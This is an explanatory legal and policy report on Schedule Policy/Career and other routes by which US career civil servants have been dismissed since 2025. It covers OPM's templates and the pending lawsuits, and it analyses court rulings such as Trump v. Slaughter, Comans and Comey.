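Hiring has changed less than dismissal. OPM's rule requires agencies to advertise the jobs and choose on merit. According to OPM, the White House personnel office plays no part in filling them, though it does review candidates for the political appointments in Schedule C and the newer Schedule G. But in later guidance, OPM (2026) reminded agencies that they did not have to rank applicants by score or use the other standard examining procedures. It said they could design a process about as fast and simple as direct hire, the shortcut for competitive-service jobs that are hard to fill. The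 earlier hiring rules still apply to attorneys and others who were already in the excepted service.

### How an agency would dismiss her

Suppose an appointee decides the supervisor's team is too slow. Before the conversion, the agency would have had to give her a chance to improve or bring a charge it could prove. OPM's *Template for Executive Branch Agency Policies on Performance-Based and Adverse Actions* removes both requirements. Her managers also do not have to impose lighter penalties first or weigh the Douglas factors. They may dismiss her "at any time for any reason consistent with mission of the agency", as long as the reason is not illegal.

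OPM has since described the acceptable reasons for dismissal more narrowly. Its June answers list performance, conduct and "mission-based" reasons, such as losing a security clearance, failing a medical requirement, letting a compulsory licence lapse or refusing a transfer to another part of the country. Agencies could already dismiss career officials for refusing a transfer, but the officials could ask MSPB to review the case. Now the agency could order the supervisor to move from Washington to Alaska and dismiss her if she declined, and MSPB could not review whether the move was necessary.

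The agency should contact OPM before it fires a Schedule Policy/Career employee. It then sends her a single letter. OPM's *Sample Termination Notice to Schedule Policy/Career Employee* (2026) provides the wording. The sample thanks her for her years of public service and states that she has no right to advance notice, a hearing or an appeal. It has a blank for giving misconduct or poor performance as the reason, but no place for the facts.

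In February, OPM told agencies not to adopt procedures that required notice of dismissal, but by late June it was advising them to set the dismissal date a reasonable time ahead, except after serious misconduct. It gave no minimum number of days and suggested that agencies could put the employee on administrative leave in the meantime. The advice may make dismissals less abrupt, but it gives the employee no right to reply to the charge, and OPM can change it again just as easily.

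Kupor's February guidance also bars agencies from using the schedule to avoid layoff rules. OPM has added that agencies must judge employees individually and should not dismiss a whole group just because the agency missed a target.

A union contract may still provide an outside check for some employees below her. Supervisors cannot belong to a federal bargaining unit, but some of the attorneys and analysts in the schedule do. OPM acknowledges that these employees may be able to file a grievance over a dismissal under an existing contract. It has told agencies to ask the Federal Labor Relations Authority, which decides who can belong to a unit, whether the converted jobs still qualify. The contracts continue to apply until the authority rules.

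### Complaining to the agency's own lawyers

The 2020 order required agencies to write their own rules against prohibited personnel practices, and OPM's February 2026 *Policy Template* shows them how. The template copies the statutory list of forbidden acts, including political discrimination, almost in full, but it differs from the statute on who decides whether a manager has broken the rules.

Suppose the supervisor lost her job a week after reporting that an appointee had steered a contract to a friend. Under the template, she would proceed as follows.

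1. She files a complaint with the agency's general counsel within 15 business days of the dismissal, or of the date when she should have learned of the problem. The complaint must set out the facts in detail and attach any evidence she has.
2. The general counsel decides whether and how to investigate, and appoints an "unbiased" official in the same office to judge the complaint.
3. The office issues a written decision within 60 days of the complaint, and can order corrective action.
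4. The decision becomes final after 15 days. In that time the agency head or the general counsel can reopen it and decide the case afresh, but the supervisor cannot demand this.

The template allows no further review, and it contains nothing like OSC's power to ask MSPB to suspend a dismissal during an investigation.

Under OPM's template on dismissals, the general counsel's office also works with the supervisor's manager to document the action against her. The same office may therefore help to prepare a dismissal and later judge whether it was retaliation. In most cabinet departments, the general counsel is a political appointee. Agencies can adapt the template to have somebody more independent decide whether a dismissal was retaliation, but nothing requires them to. OPM revised the template on 8 June, and its sample dismissal letter of the same date still refers complaints to the general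 counsel and suggests the limit of 15 business days.

OPM argues that protection against retaliation continues, but only part of it does. The supervisor can still report wrongdoing to OSC, her agency's inspector general or Congress, but she has lost the right to ask OSC for help if the agency punishes her for the report. The laws that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission administers still protect her from discrimination by race, sex, age or disability, but they do not cover party affiliation.

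### Political support and faithful implementation

Order 14171 added a paragraph on loyalty to the 2020 text. It requires employees in the schedule to "faithfully implement" the administration's policies as well as they can, while keeping their oath to the Constitution and recognising that executive authority belongs to the president alone. They can be dismissed for failing to do so, but they do not have to support the president or the policies personally or politically.

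The two halves are compatible in principle, because the supervisor can vote against the president and think a new regulation foolish as long as she gets it written. But deciding which half applies can be difficult. Suppose her team takes five months over a draft that an appointee wanted in two. She says the legal analysis needed the time, while he believes she delayed it because she disliked the policy. Under chapter 75, the agency would have had to prove its version to the MSPB, but now it can fire her if it accepts the appointee's belief.

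The ban on political dismissals is harder to enforce. If the supervisor thinks the appointee's real reason was her donations to the other party, she has to persuade the agency's general counsel after she has lost her job. She cannot rely directly on the sentence about political support, because the order states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. The courts would decide whether she could bring a constitutional claim.

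OPM's main answer is that hiring rules remove the motive for political dismissals. In its final rule, it notes that the reformers behind the Pendleton Act deliberately left officials removable at will, because they expected few political firings as long as a party could not give the vacant jobs to its supporters. This is a reasonable argument about patronage, although Congress found it necessary to restrict dismissals in 1912. It is weaker when an administration wants to remove an official who is in its way, because the dismissal then serves its purpose no matter who fills the job, or whether anyone does.

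### Has anyone lost a job?

No dismissal under Schedule Policy/Career is publicly known as of early December 2026, six months after the first conversions. Bednar wrote in June that immediate, unexplained removals would confirm critics' worst fears, and that the lawsuits might make the administration cautious. The lack of known dismissals is consistent with such caution.

It is weak evidence that no dismissals have happened, however. Agencies do not have to announce dismissals, and an official who hopes for another government job has reason to keep quiet. Some officials may also have retired before they were dismissed. OPM encourages agencies to let an employee who has received a dismissal notice choose a retirement date up to 30 days away, and requires agencies to record that she retired instead of being dismissed. OPM also asks agencies to contact it before every dismissal, so with those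 records it should be able to count both the officials who were dismissed and those who retired first.

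## Whether the conversions are lawful

No court has yet decided whether a president may put career officials in Schedule Policy/Career. Three lawsuits are under way. The National Treasury Employees Union (NTEU) filed the first on the day Trump signed the 2025 order. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a non-profit that gives legal help to environmental officials, sued eight days later, and several large unions have asked to join its case. Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, and the National Active and Retired Federal Employees Association sued together in February 2025.

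### Whether the phrase covers career staff

The government's case depends on the exclusion in section 7511 for jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character". According to the Government Accountability Project's *Amended Complaint* (2026), Congress meant these words to describe only political appointees.

The argument is mainly historical. When President Eisenhower created Schedule C for political appointees in 1953, he described their jobs as "confidential or policy-determining". Congress expanded on his wording in a 1978 exclusion. The Senate committee explained that this exclusion extended the one for Senate-confirmed appointees and covered jobs then in Schedule C or a similar non-career category at higher grades. In a 1989 report on the bill that gave most excepted-service employees appeal rights, a House committee wrote that the key was whether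 employees could expect to keep their jobs. It said that lawyers, teachers, chaplains and scientists could, but presidential and Schedule C appointees could not. MSPB took the same view in a 1997 case, calling Congress's wording "a shorthand way of describing positions to be filled by 'political appointees'".

OPM relies on the text instead. In passages of its final rule that Government Accountability Project quotes, OPM denies that the phrase is a term of art and reads each part as a separate description of jobs that "include but are not limited to political appointments". The wording supports OPM here. The disputed phrase describes jobs, not how people got them, and Congress could have used a plainer label, since the 1978 Act calls political members of the Senior Executive Service "noncareer appointees". In ordinary English, a career official who decides what goes into a regulation has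 a policy-making job. The government also argued in *Memorandum in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), its brief in the environmental group's case, that courts should avoid a reading that casts doubt on the president's constitutional authority.

The challengers also point to four other statutes that define a "political appointee" to include someone whose job the government exempted from the competitive service because of this same policy-influencing character. On OPM's reading, a career official covered by one of those statutes would become a political appointee as soon as the president converted her job, even though the schedule is for career positions.

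The legislative history supports the challengers, but the statute's plain wording favours the government. The Supreme Court's current majority usually gives committee reports little weight, which would help the government if a case reached it.

Government Accountability Project also argues that even if the phrase can cover career staff, many of the converted jobs do not influence policy. Its examples include a Navy planner of cyber training, a Navy economist who models how plans affect personnel, and the head of a local office that investigates discrimination complaints. It also found that the list includes contract specialists at the Defense Department but not similar jobs at other agencies. The duties in these examples come from job advertisements, which may not match the position descriptions in the June order, but outsiders have little else to check because the administration has not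 published its reasons for including each job.

### What *Loper Bright* changes

Until 2024, the *Chevron* doctrine required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that it administered, so OPM could have won this argument without having the better reading. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, holding that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

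OPM therefore cannot win just by showing that its reading is reasonable. The same limit applies to the challengers' use of OPM's 2024 definition. Under *Loper Bright*, however, judges can still learn from an interpretation that an agency has held consistently since a law passed. The challengers say that from 1978 until the 2020 order, the executive branch applied the phrase only to political appointees.

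The decision may not help them much against the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) notes that the Court based its ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act and did not consider presidents' interpretations in executive orders. Section 7511 also assigns the president to determine which jobs have the required character. A judge could interpret the phrase without deferring to anyone and still leave the president wide discretion over which jobs fit it.

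### "Necessary" exceptions and *NTEU v. Horner*

The president needs a second power to move a job out of the competitive service. Section 3302 of title 5 lets him make "necessary exceptions" to that service, as far as "conditions of good administration warrant".

The main precedent on these words is *NTEU v. Horner* (1988). OPM had moved a group of competitive-service jobs into Schedule B, part of the excepted service, saying that new examinations for them would cost too much to write. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found that OPM had not supported this claim and ruled the move arbitrary and capricious. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court also held that section 3302 and related provisions require judges to review such decisions meaningfully. OPM could exempt jobs only when this was "necessary" for good administration.

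Trump's June 2026 order declares that its exceptions are necessary and that good administration warrants them. Like the 2020 order, it relies on survey results. Barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and two-thirds of senior executives said their agencies rarely or never reassigned or dismissed underperforming managers. Government Accountability Project objects that the surveys measure perceptions, and that OPM has no evidence that people in policy jobs perform worse or misbehave more than other employees.

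OPM distinguishes *Horner* by saying that it "has explained at length its decision". The challengers reply that the explanation is weak. They allege in their complaint that OPM counted submissions from the administration's own appointees as agency comments. They also allege that it relied heavily on *Tales from the Swamp*, James Sherk's report on officials who resisted Trump, without mentioning that Sherk now works at the White House and helped design the schedule.

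The government's reasons also do not fit section 3302 well. The competitive service is defined by its hiring rules, and OPM still requires agencies to advertise converted jobs and choose on merit. Exempting the jobs from those rules therefore changes hiring much less than it changes dismissal. The government can argue that good administration includes being able to remove poor performers. *Horner* does not settle whether that argument works, because OPM's reason in that case concerned the cost of hiring.

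### When the president makes the decision himself

NTEU won *Horner* against OPM, but the president makes the placements in Schedule Policy/Career himself, and under *Franklin v. Massachusetts* the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover his decisions. The challengers have two ways around this.

Opponents can challenge OPM's rule, which is an agency action. Government Accountability Project asks the court to set it aside as contrary to the 1978 Act and poorly reasoned. A win could help converted officials even if the June order survived, because a court that sets aside a rule normally revives the one it replaced. In this case, that is the 2024 rule, which let employees keep the protection they had earned. The government could respond that the president can suspend that provision too, as he suspended other parts of the 2024 rule in January 2025.

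They can also sue over the order itself by claiming that the president exceeded his legal powers, or acted *ultra vires*. Courts seldom uphold such claims. In the environmental group's case, the government argued that such claims require an "unambiguous lack of authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump*.

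The outcome could depend on whether a judge reviews OPM's rule under the Act or only the president's order. Under the Act, the challengers win on section 7511 if their reading is the better one. If only the order is reviewed, they may have to show that no reasonable reading supports the president, which would be hard because the words of section 7511 fit many senior career jobs so well.

Government Accountability Project also claims that the president violated the separation of powers by overriding Congress's rules for the civil service. The government's 2025 brief cites *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution.

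### Tenure as property

The GS-15 supervisor whose job the June order converted had spent 12 years in the competitive service. Until then, her agency could dismiss her only for cause or unacceptable performance, which gave her a property interest in her job under the Supreme Court's *Loudermill* decision. Government Accountability Project argues that the Fifth Amendment entitled her to notice and a chance to object before the government removed that protection. OPM expected about 45,000 serving employees to lose their protection, but it said in its rule that the government will not provide "individualized due process".

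A hearing could make a difference to her because she could try to show that her position description is out of date, or that a colleague with the same duties is not in the schedule. Some converted employees have reported that their descriptions do not match their work.

The government's brief cites cases such as *Gattis v. Gravett* (1986), in which a state legislature had removed public employees' job protection by law. Courts have held that passing such a law is all the process the employees are due, because a legislature that grants a benefit to a group can also withdraw it. But the president, not Congress, withdrew the supervisor's protection, using an exclusion that Congress had never clearly applied to jobs like hers. The government can reply that her protection was always subject to that exclusion. The challengers can point to *Roth v. Brownell*, the D.C. Circuit decision that OPM cited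 in 2024, in which an employee kept his appeal rights after a similar move.

The Congressional Research Service thinks employees' property interest would be "less clear" if the executive order and the agencies' actions survived the other challenges. Converted officials might then have no more right to a hearing than Schedule C appointees. Winning on due process would also achieve less than winning on the statute, because the supervisor would get a procedure for contesting her conversion but could still lose, and people hired into the schedule since June would have no earlier protection to defend.

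### Where the cases stand in December 2026

All three cases were on hold for much of 2025 while OPM wrote its rule. The published dockets show no request for a preliminary injunction, which could have blocked the conversions while the cases were pending, and no ruling on the schedule's legality since the June order.

Government Accountability Project's case is the furthest along. The government moved to dismiss it on 24 August, arguing that the court has no power to hear it. The plaintiffs replied in October with statements from seven members of the retirees' association who hold converted jobs, and asked the court to keep their names secret, which the government opposes. The government filed its final brief on the motion on 6 November. Judge Paul Friedman had not ruled by 16 November, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project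 v. United States Office of Personnel Management*.

NTEU revised its complaint two weeks after the June order, and the government moved to dismiss that case on 7 October, also for lack of jurisdiction. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump* shows no ruling by 18 October. NTEU (2025) has filed a separate records lawsuit to obtain the agencies' lists of positions.

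The Maryland case, brought by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, has moved the least. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), the largest federal union, dropped its separate lawsuit in November 2025 so that the plaintiffs could join the Maryland case, according to Karira, Price and Martire's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2025). In March 2026 the environmental group asked to file its *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which adds AFGE and other unions and challenges OPM's final rule. By 19 October the docket showed no decision on the request, so the complaint formally before the court is still the one from March 2025, filed before OPM proposed the rule.

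In 2025 the government asked the court to dismiss the Maryland case, partly because it came too early. The government said that the group suing was complaining about "speculative possibilities and third-party reactions", and that the policy might never be enforced against it. Those arguments are weaker now that the president has converted about 8,000 people. The seven officials' statements should help Government Accountability Project and the retirees' association show that the policy has affected real people.

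A more serious obstacle is that courts often require federal employees to take their complaints to MSPB and similar bodies first. Judges have dismissed two other union lawsuits, according to AFGE, at least partly for lack of jurisdiction. One concerned the government's 2025 offer to pay employees who agreed to resign, and the other the closure of the US Agency for International Development. Both appeals were still pending in early October. But in a case about collective bargaining, a federal appeals court rejected the government's argument that the unions had to go to the Federal Labor Relations Authority.

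The Supreme Court also sided with the government in a related dispute, Whitehurst reports in *Supreme Court sides with Trump in dispute over immigration judges speech restrictions*. It overturned a ruling that had let immigration judges sue over limits on their public speeches. The lower court had questioned whether the complaint system for federal employees still worked after Trump fired some of its top officials.

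Converted officials can reply that they have no complaint system to use, because OPM says they cannot appeal to MSPB. That argument may fail under *United States v. Fausto* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that an employee whom the 1978 Act left without an appeal could not sue in a different court instead. If judges apply *Fausto* to the conversions, they could dismiss the cases without deciding whether the schedule is lawful.

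If the cases go ahead, *Horner* and *Roth v. Brownell* will bind the two judges in Washington, because the appeals court above them issued both decisions. The Maryland judge can find the decisions persuasive but does not have to follow them.

### Whether a short first list helps the government

Bednar suggests that the administration kept the June list short to win a favourable precedent before converting more jobs. This fits the way courts judge broad challenges. In its 2025 brief, the government called the Maryland lawsuit a facial challenge, an attack on the whole policy rather than on its use against a particular person. It cited *United States v. Salerno* (1987), under which someone making a facial challenge generally has to show that the policy could never be applied lawfully. The government could then win by pointing to some jobs that clearly fit the phrase, and a GS-15 director who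 shapes regulations is a better example than a GS-9 assistant who circulates drafts.

Agencies recommended some GS-9 and GS-10 jobs in 2025, according to Government Accountability Project, but these do not seem to be on the June list. OPM also wrote in February, after first reviewing the agencies' recommendations, that its estimate of 50,000 conversions was reasonable. Both suggest that the administration had more jobs in mind than the 8,000 it converted, but they do not show that it held the others back because of the lawsuits.

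A short list does not help the government answer the challengers' main argument, which is that the phrase covers only political appointees. If they are right, the GS-15 director is as protected as the GS-9 assistant. If the government won because the judge found that the president has wide discretion to decide which career jobs influence policy, the next list would be much easier to defend. But if the judge held only that senior managers' jobs fit the phrase, analysts at GS-13 could still argue that theirs did not.

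### What Congress could change

Congress can amend sections 7511 and 3302. It could define the disputed phrase, for example by putting either the 2024 rule or the 2026 rule into statute. The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring the president to explain conversions the way agencies must explain their decisions, which would reduce the advantage of having him sign them. Congress could also bar agencies from spending money on conversions, just as it uses its annual spending laws to stop the Internal Revenue Service from issuing certain rules on non-profits. It could include the ban in a larger bill that the president wants to sign, but would have to renew it every year.

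The main bill against the schedule is the Saving the Civil Service Act, which Democrats introduced in both chambers. It would limit the executive branch's power to reclassify civil service jobs, allowing exceptions from the competitive service only under the five schedules that existed before October 2020, which do not include Schedule Policy/Career. The bill is older than the June order, so Congress might need to add a provision for the people the president has already converted.

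Trump would have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters would have to introduce it again.

### What a later president could undo

Without a new statute, each president can decide whether to keep the schedule. Biden revoked the 2020 order two days after taking office, and a future president could just as quickly return the converted jobs to their old categories. OPM would need longer to restore the 2024 safeguards, because it would have to go through rulemaking again.

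Revoking the order would not reinstate officials whom agencies had already dismissed. They would have no pending MSPB appeals to revive, and other people might hold their jobs. By restoring the old protections, the new president could make those replacements as hard to dismiss as their predecessors were, because OPM's rule gives people hired into the schedule competitive status after two years in the same or similar work.

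A court ruling that the conversions were unlawful might help dismissed officials more, because it could support claims for reinstatement and back pay. But appeals could take years, and by then many officials might have retired or built careers elsewhere.

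## Other ways career officials have been removed or replaced since 2025

Schedule Policy/Career accounts for almost none of the departures from the federal workforce since January 2025. The first conversions came in June 2026 and have led to no publicly known dismissals. The workforce had already shrunk by about a tenth in 2025. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said about 317,000 employees left that year and about 68,000 joined, a net loss of roughly 249,000. Some of those who left would have retired or changed jobs anyway.

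Later totals are hard to check. Government Executive reported that OPM took workforce data off its website in early December 2026 while it assessed whether it had published more than intended. Some parts of the government have shrunk much faster than average. A union-led survey found that the diplomatic workforce had lost about 25 per cent of its people.

### Resignations and layoffs

The largest group resigned under an offer OPM made on 28 January 2025, which gave most federal employees full pay until the end of September if they agreed to leave. OPM warned that it could not promise those who stayed that their jobs would last. About 154,000 people had accepted by that summer, by OPM's count. An employee who resigns voluntarily generally cannot appeal to MSPB, so the agency does not have to prove misconduct or poor performance. Unions sued, but in February 2025 George O'Toole, a federal judge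 in Boston, let the offer go ahead without deciding whether it was lawful. He found that the unions lacked a direct stake in the offer and that his court probably had no jurisdiction.

Layoffs, which the government calls reductions in force, also require no finding against the employee. An agency can abolish jobs because it lacks work or money or is reorganising. Rules that have traditionally counted type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance then determine who stays. In February 2025 Trump ordered agencies to prepare large-scale layoffs. A federal judge in California blocked the plans in May, but the Supreme Court lifted her injunction in July. The Court thought the president's order was probably lawful but did not rule on any particular agency's plan, so opponents had to challenge the layoffs one agency at a time.

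Congress reversed one set of layoffs. Agencies sent notices to about 4,000 employees during the October 2025 government shutdown, and the law that ended the shutdown cancelled them.

Kupor predicted in August 2025 that about four in five of that year's departures would be voluntary. That description overstates how many people left freely, since many accepted the resignation offer because they expected their agency to lay them off if they stayed.

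### The mass dismissal of people on probation

New federal employees usually serve a probationary or trial period of one or two years, during which most lack chapter 75's protections. In early 2025, agencies dismissed 25,406 of these employees in less than a month. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. United States Office of Personnel Management* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used OPM's emails to trace how the dismissals happened.

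On inauguration day, OPM's acting director told agencies to send lists of all their probationary employees within four days. OPM later asked for updates as often as once a day. It gave agencies until 13 February, later extended to 17 February, to dismiss all probationary employees they had not identified as "mission-critical". An agency that wanted to keep someone had to explain why.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, told OPM in January that it had decided to keep all 20 of its probationary employees. The board's chair wrote again in February to explain that 13 of the 20 were investigating the recent air collision in Washington and that six others were working on a plane crash in Philadelphia and a bridge collapse in Baltimore. An adviser at OPM agreed to exempt them only after that.

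OPM also gave agencies a template letter that gave the employee's performance as the reason for each dismissal. OPM did not ask agencies to assess anyone's performance, and it told them that an employee did not need to have received any particular rating to be dismissed.

The government argued in court that OPM had only offered guidance. Its brief quoted an OPM email as telling agencies that they could exempt whomever they wanted from the president's directive to shrink the workforce. Alsup found that the part about the president's directive was not in the email. He ruled in September 2025 that Congress had given each agency the power to dismiss its own staff, that OPM had unlawfully taken over this power, and that the stated reason was a pretext.

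He declared the dismissals unlawful and permanently barred OPM from ordering other agencies to fire people, outside a narrow exception in its regulations. He did not give anyone their job back, because the Supreme Court had already paused his earlier order reinstating employees at six agencies, and he concluded that the Court would overturn another. By September, many of the employees had also found other work, and some of their old posts no longer existed.

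The ruling limits OPM more than it limits agencies. An agency head who independently chose to dismiss the same people, and gave an honest reason, would not have broken the rule Alsup applied. An April 2025 executive order also made probationary employees easier to remove. They now lose their jobs at the end of their probationary period unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest.

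### The suitability and forced-ranking rules

Two sets of OPM rules from 2026 concern employees who have finished probation. The first covers suitability, the government's check on an applicant's character and conduct. In June 2025, on the president's instructions, OPM proposed to apply the same check to employees' conduct after they are hired, and to let OPM direct an agency to remove someone who fails it. The proposed grounds included failing to file tax returns and refusing to certify compliance with a non-disclosure obligation.

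This approach gives OPM a role in dismissals that Alsup found it did not have in early 2025. But a suitability case concerns a particular employee's conduct, while OPM's probationary directive covered whole groups of people regardless of their conduct.

The forced-ranking rules limit the share of employees who can receive the highest performance ratings. They do not dismiss anyone directly. An analyst who loses a top rating because her office has used up its quota does not become an unacceptable performer under chapter 43. But ratings affect bonuses and can affect who is kept in a layoff, so she could later lose her job because of the quota. Both sets of rules came too late to explain the departures of 2025.

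### Dismissals that cite the Constitution

The methods described so far rely on powers that statutes give agencies or OPM, even if a court later finds that the government exceeded them. An Article II firing instead rests on the claim that the Constitution lets the president remove an official regardless of what the civil service statutes require.

Mary Comans was the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and a career member of the Senior Executive Service. On 11 February 2025 she received a memorandum removing her immediately, which cited Article II of the Constitution and said the president had directed the dismissal. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Comans v. Executive Office of the President*, the memorandum did not allege that she had failed to carry out the law. In public, however, the Department of Homeland Security accused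 her and three colleagues of making "egregious payments" for luxury hotels for migrants, NOTUS reported. If the department had evidence of misconduct, it could have brought a charge under the statute and defended it before the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), but by citing Article II it claimed that it did not have to.

The Justice Department alone had sent at least 158 dismissal letters citing Article II by April 2026, according to *Trump's Power To Fire Federal Employees Can Be Challenged in Court*. That is far fewer than the 25,406 probationary dismissals. But an agency can use Article II against officials who have completed probation and whose jobs have not been converted, so the legal theory matters more than the number of letters so far.

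### What the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*

In June 2026 the Supreme Court accepted a version of the theory for agency leaders. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. A law let the president remove its commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

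In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices held that the statutory limit was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned as follows:

1. Article II gives the executive power to one person, the president.
2. He cannot carry out the laws alone, so officers exercise part of that power for him.
3. Voters can hold him responsible for what those officers do only if he controls them.
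4. He cannot control them unless he can remove them, so Congress may not take that power away.

The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues in federal court. The Supreme Court treated all three as executive powers. It overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from removal on the theory that their work was not really executive.

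Roberts wrote that the decision did not "determine the fate of officials not before us". He left aside the judges of specialist courts such as the Tax Court. On the same day, the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal in *Trump v. Cook*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the majority also did not explicitly address officials below the heads of agencies. It adds that the decision may have implications for civil service tenure, which rests largely on the Court's nineteenth-century opinions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her dissent that the majority had left civil servants' position unclear.

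### Whether the reasoning reaches career officials

Constitutional law divides executive branch workers into three groups. Principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries and FTC commissioners, need Senate confirmation and answer to the president. Inferior officers exercise "significant authority" under a principal officer's supervision. Everyone else is an employee. Most career officials are employees, but some are inferior officers. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) lists assistant US attorneys, immigration judges and administrative law judges as examples.

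The main precedent on inferior officers is *United States v. Perkins* (1886). The Navy had dismissed a cadet engineer to save money, even though a statute required a failed examination or a court-martial first. The Supreme Court ruled for the engineer, holding that when Congress lets the head of a department appoint an inferior officer, Congress can also restrict how that officer is removed.

The Trump administration argues that *Slaughter* leaves little of this rule in force. It says Congress can still protect only officials who hold no executive power or whose functions have traditionally been outside the executive branch. Parts of the decision support this reading. The Court's official summary quotes James Madison's description of a "chain of dependence" from "the lowest officers" up to the president. The administration also relies on a line in *Seila Law* (2020), which described the *Perkins*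 exception as covering inferior officers "with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority". That description would exclude most senior career officials from the exception.

Baker and his co-authors reply that *Slaughter* itself relies on authorities that accept limits on removing inferior officers. One is Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century justice. He wrote that Congress could correct abuses of the power to remove these officers, who he thought held perhaps 99 in 100 of the government's lucrative offices. The *Slaughter* majority inserts "of principal officers" in brackets when it quotes Story's view that Congress could not restrict removals.

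They also argue that the president can control inferior officers without firing them. A principal officer can override an inferior officer's decision, and the president can fire a principal officer who refuses to do so. This is a good answer when an inferior officer makes a decision the administration dislikes. It is less convincing when the complaint is that she works slowly or withholds advice, because her superior then has no decision to override.

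Two district judges have ruled on the question since *Slaughter*, and both rejected the administration's position. In Comans's case, Judge Michael Nachmanoff asked in July 2026 whether the limits on her removal stopped the president from performing his constitutional duty, and answered with "a clear 'no'". He doubted that she was an inferior officer but did not need to settle the point, because *Perkins* would protect her either way.

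The other case concerned Maurene Comey, who had been a federal prosecutor in Manhattan for nearly ten years. Bednar (2026), in *Can the Attorney General Remove Assistant U.S. Attorneys at Will?*, reports that she was rated "outstanding" in every annual review from 2019 to 2024. On 16 July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed her by email, citing Article II and "the laws of the United States". She alleges that she was really dismissed because her father is James Comey, the former FBI director whom Trump has long regarded as an enemy, or because of her own perceived politics.

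Judge Jesse Furman (2026) ruled for Comey in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* on 26 October. The department had cited a statute under which every assistant US attorney "is subject to removal by the Attorney General". Furman read that statute as establishing who can remove a prosecutor, and the Civil Service Reform Act as establishing how and for what reasons. The department also argued that Congress cannot regulate the removal of prosecutors because they exercise powers that belong exclusively to the president. Furman answered that nearly two centuries of Supreme Court precedent allow Congress to restrict the removal of inferior officers, and that a lower court cannot treat those decisions as overruled.

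Neither official has returned to her old job as a result. Furman awarded Comey back pay and retroactive reinstatement only until 20 December 2025, because he inferred that she had accepted another job by then. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Comans v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) records judgment for Comans on three of her seven claims. The judgment entitled her to a hearing to answer the accusations against her, but not to an immediate return to FEMA or its payroll, according to Law & Crime. The Justice Department plans to appeal the Comey ruling, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (2026).

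The two judges had to follow *Perkins*, but the Supreme Court could overrule it. The line between inferior officers and employees would then decide who kept their protection, and Baker and his co-authors show that this line has little to do with rank. Comans supervised about 450 people and administered a budget of roughly $45 billion, yet most of her work was managing and advising. She was probably an inferior officer because FEMA regulations let her approve certain spending decisions on disaster costs. Another official with the same title and grade could be an employee if her agency's regulations gave the equivalent decisions to someone else.

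By this test, the GS-15 supervisor of regulatory analysts would probably be an employee, since her team drafts rules that somebody else signs. A certifying officer, whose signature has legal force, would be more likely to count as an officer in the constitutional sense. So even if the administration won the constitutional argument about officers, it would still need Schedule Policy/Career to remove people who influence policy through drafting and advice.

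*Slaughter* gives less support for dismissing employees at will. Its rule covers subordinates "who exercise the President's power", and an analyst who prepares papers for an officer to approve arguably exercises none. But the opinion also says the president must be able to remove everyone within his "general administrative control", which, read literally, could include the analyst. The Court has not said whether it meant to include such employees.

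### The limits that other laws set

The government has also used Article II to defend dismissals that may have broken laws against discrimination. The Justice Department fired Tania Nemer, an immigration judge in Ohio, 15 days after Trump's inauguration. Immigration judges are employees of the department and do not have the lifetime tenure of other federal judges. Nemer claims that the department discriminated against her in violation of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and violated her First Amendment rights. Her case does not depend on the ordinary dismissal procedure because she was still in her two-year probationary period.

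On 1 December 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to dismiss Nemer's case. *Trump cannot simply fire 'all recently hired female immigration judges nationwide'* (Naham, 2026) reports that she called the department's view of the president's power "sweeping" and "without limit". She concluded that Article II does not free the executive branch to violate Title VII or the First Amendment when it dismisses immigration judges. Nemer can now seek evidence from the government, but she still has to prove that it acted for an illegal reason.

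Other former immigration judges have made similar claims. One, who is suing in California, says she lost her post because she is Black, is a woman and used to represent immigrants. She alleges that the department fired dozens of judges in similar positions or denied them permanent jobs, according to Law360's *Ex-Immigration Judge Says Firing Part Of Biased Anti-DEI Push*.

If the government won on this point, an unlimited removal power would take away protection against discrimination, at least from inferior officers. Even officials in Schedule Policy/Career keep that protection.

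### Which court or board hears the case

Federal employees normally have to appeal a dismissal to MSPB before they can go to court. Two immigration judges, Jackler and Jaroch, appealed to MSPB after being fired under Article II. MSPB's two members held that, because of Article II, they had no jurisdiction over the removal of anyone an agency could characterise as an inferior officer. An agency may therefore be able to prevent an appeal by how it describes the employee's job.

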